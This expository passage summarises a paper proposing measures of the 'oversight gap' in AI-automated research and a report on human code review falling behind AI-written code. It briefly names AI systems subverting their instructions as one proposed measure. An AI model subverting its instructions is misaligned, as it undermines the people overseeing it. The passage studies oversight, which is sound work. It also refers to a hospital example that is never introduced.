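*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking oversight where AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much the company achieves. It distinguishes both amounts from oversight capacity, which includes staff, expertise and monitoring tools that a company may have but not use.

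Suppose the hospital's software changes need 500 hours of review a week, its reviewers have 80 hours, and managers assign 60 of those to other work. The oversight gap is then 480 hours, 60 of which come from a management decision that no theorem or tool affects. A widening oversight gap is therefore not by itself evidence that systems have become harder to verify.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly and free up people's time, but they also produce more work to review, and people who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. A retrospective count of defects that got past review would be among the most informative, but it would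 take the most effort. Nobody can yet combine these measures into a single figure for the gap.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports measurements for ordinary software. At the company that had told its engineers to double their output, the number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level by April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

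For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end. Changes without any human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99. Changes with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and handled most of the additional load by approving changes without comment. The clearest interpretation is a budget limit, in which each person has a fixed and scarce amount of careful attention.

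The effect on quality is less clear. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the people who approved changes silently may never have caught much. But a fault leads to a reversal or a fix only if someone notices it. The hospital's rounding error could stay in the software for months before a patient needed a dose small enough to trigger it. The figures also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and nobody randomly assigned changes to human or automated review.

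The company could learn more by taking a random sample of the changes it approved without comment and paying skilled reviewers to examine each one for as long as they wanted. Any serious faults they found could have been caught with more time. The company could then plant faults in a second sample and give reviewers the same unlimited time. If they still missed many, hiring more reviewers of the same kind would not be enough, and the company would have to try different tools or give reviewers more information.
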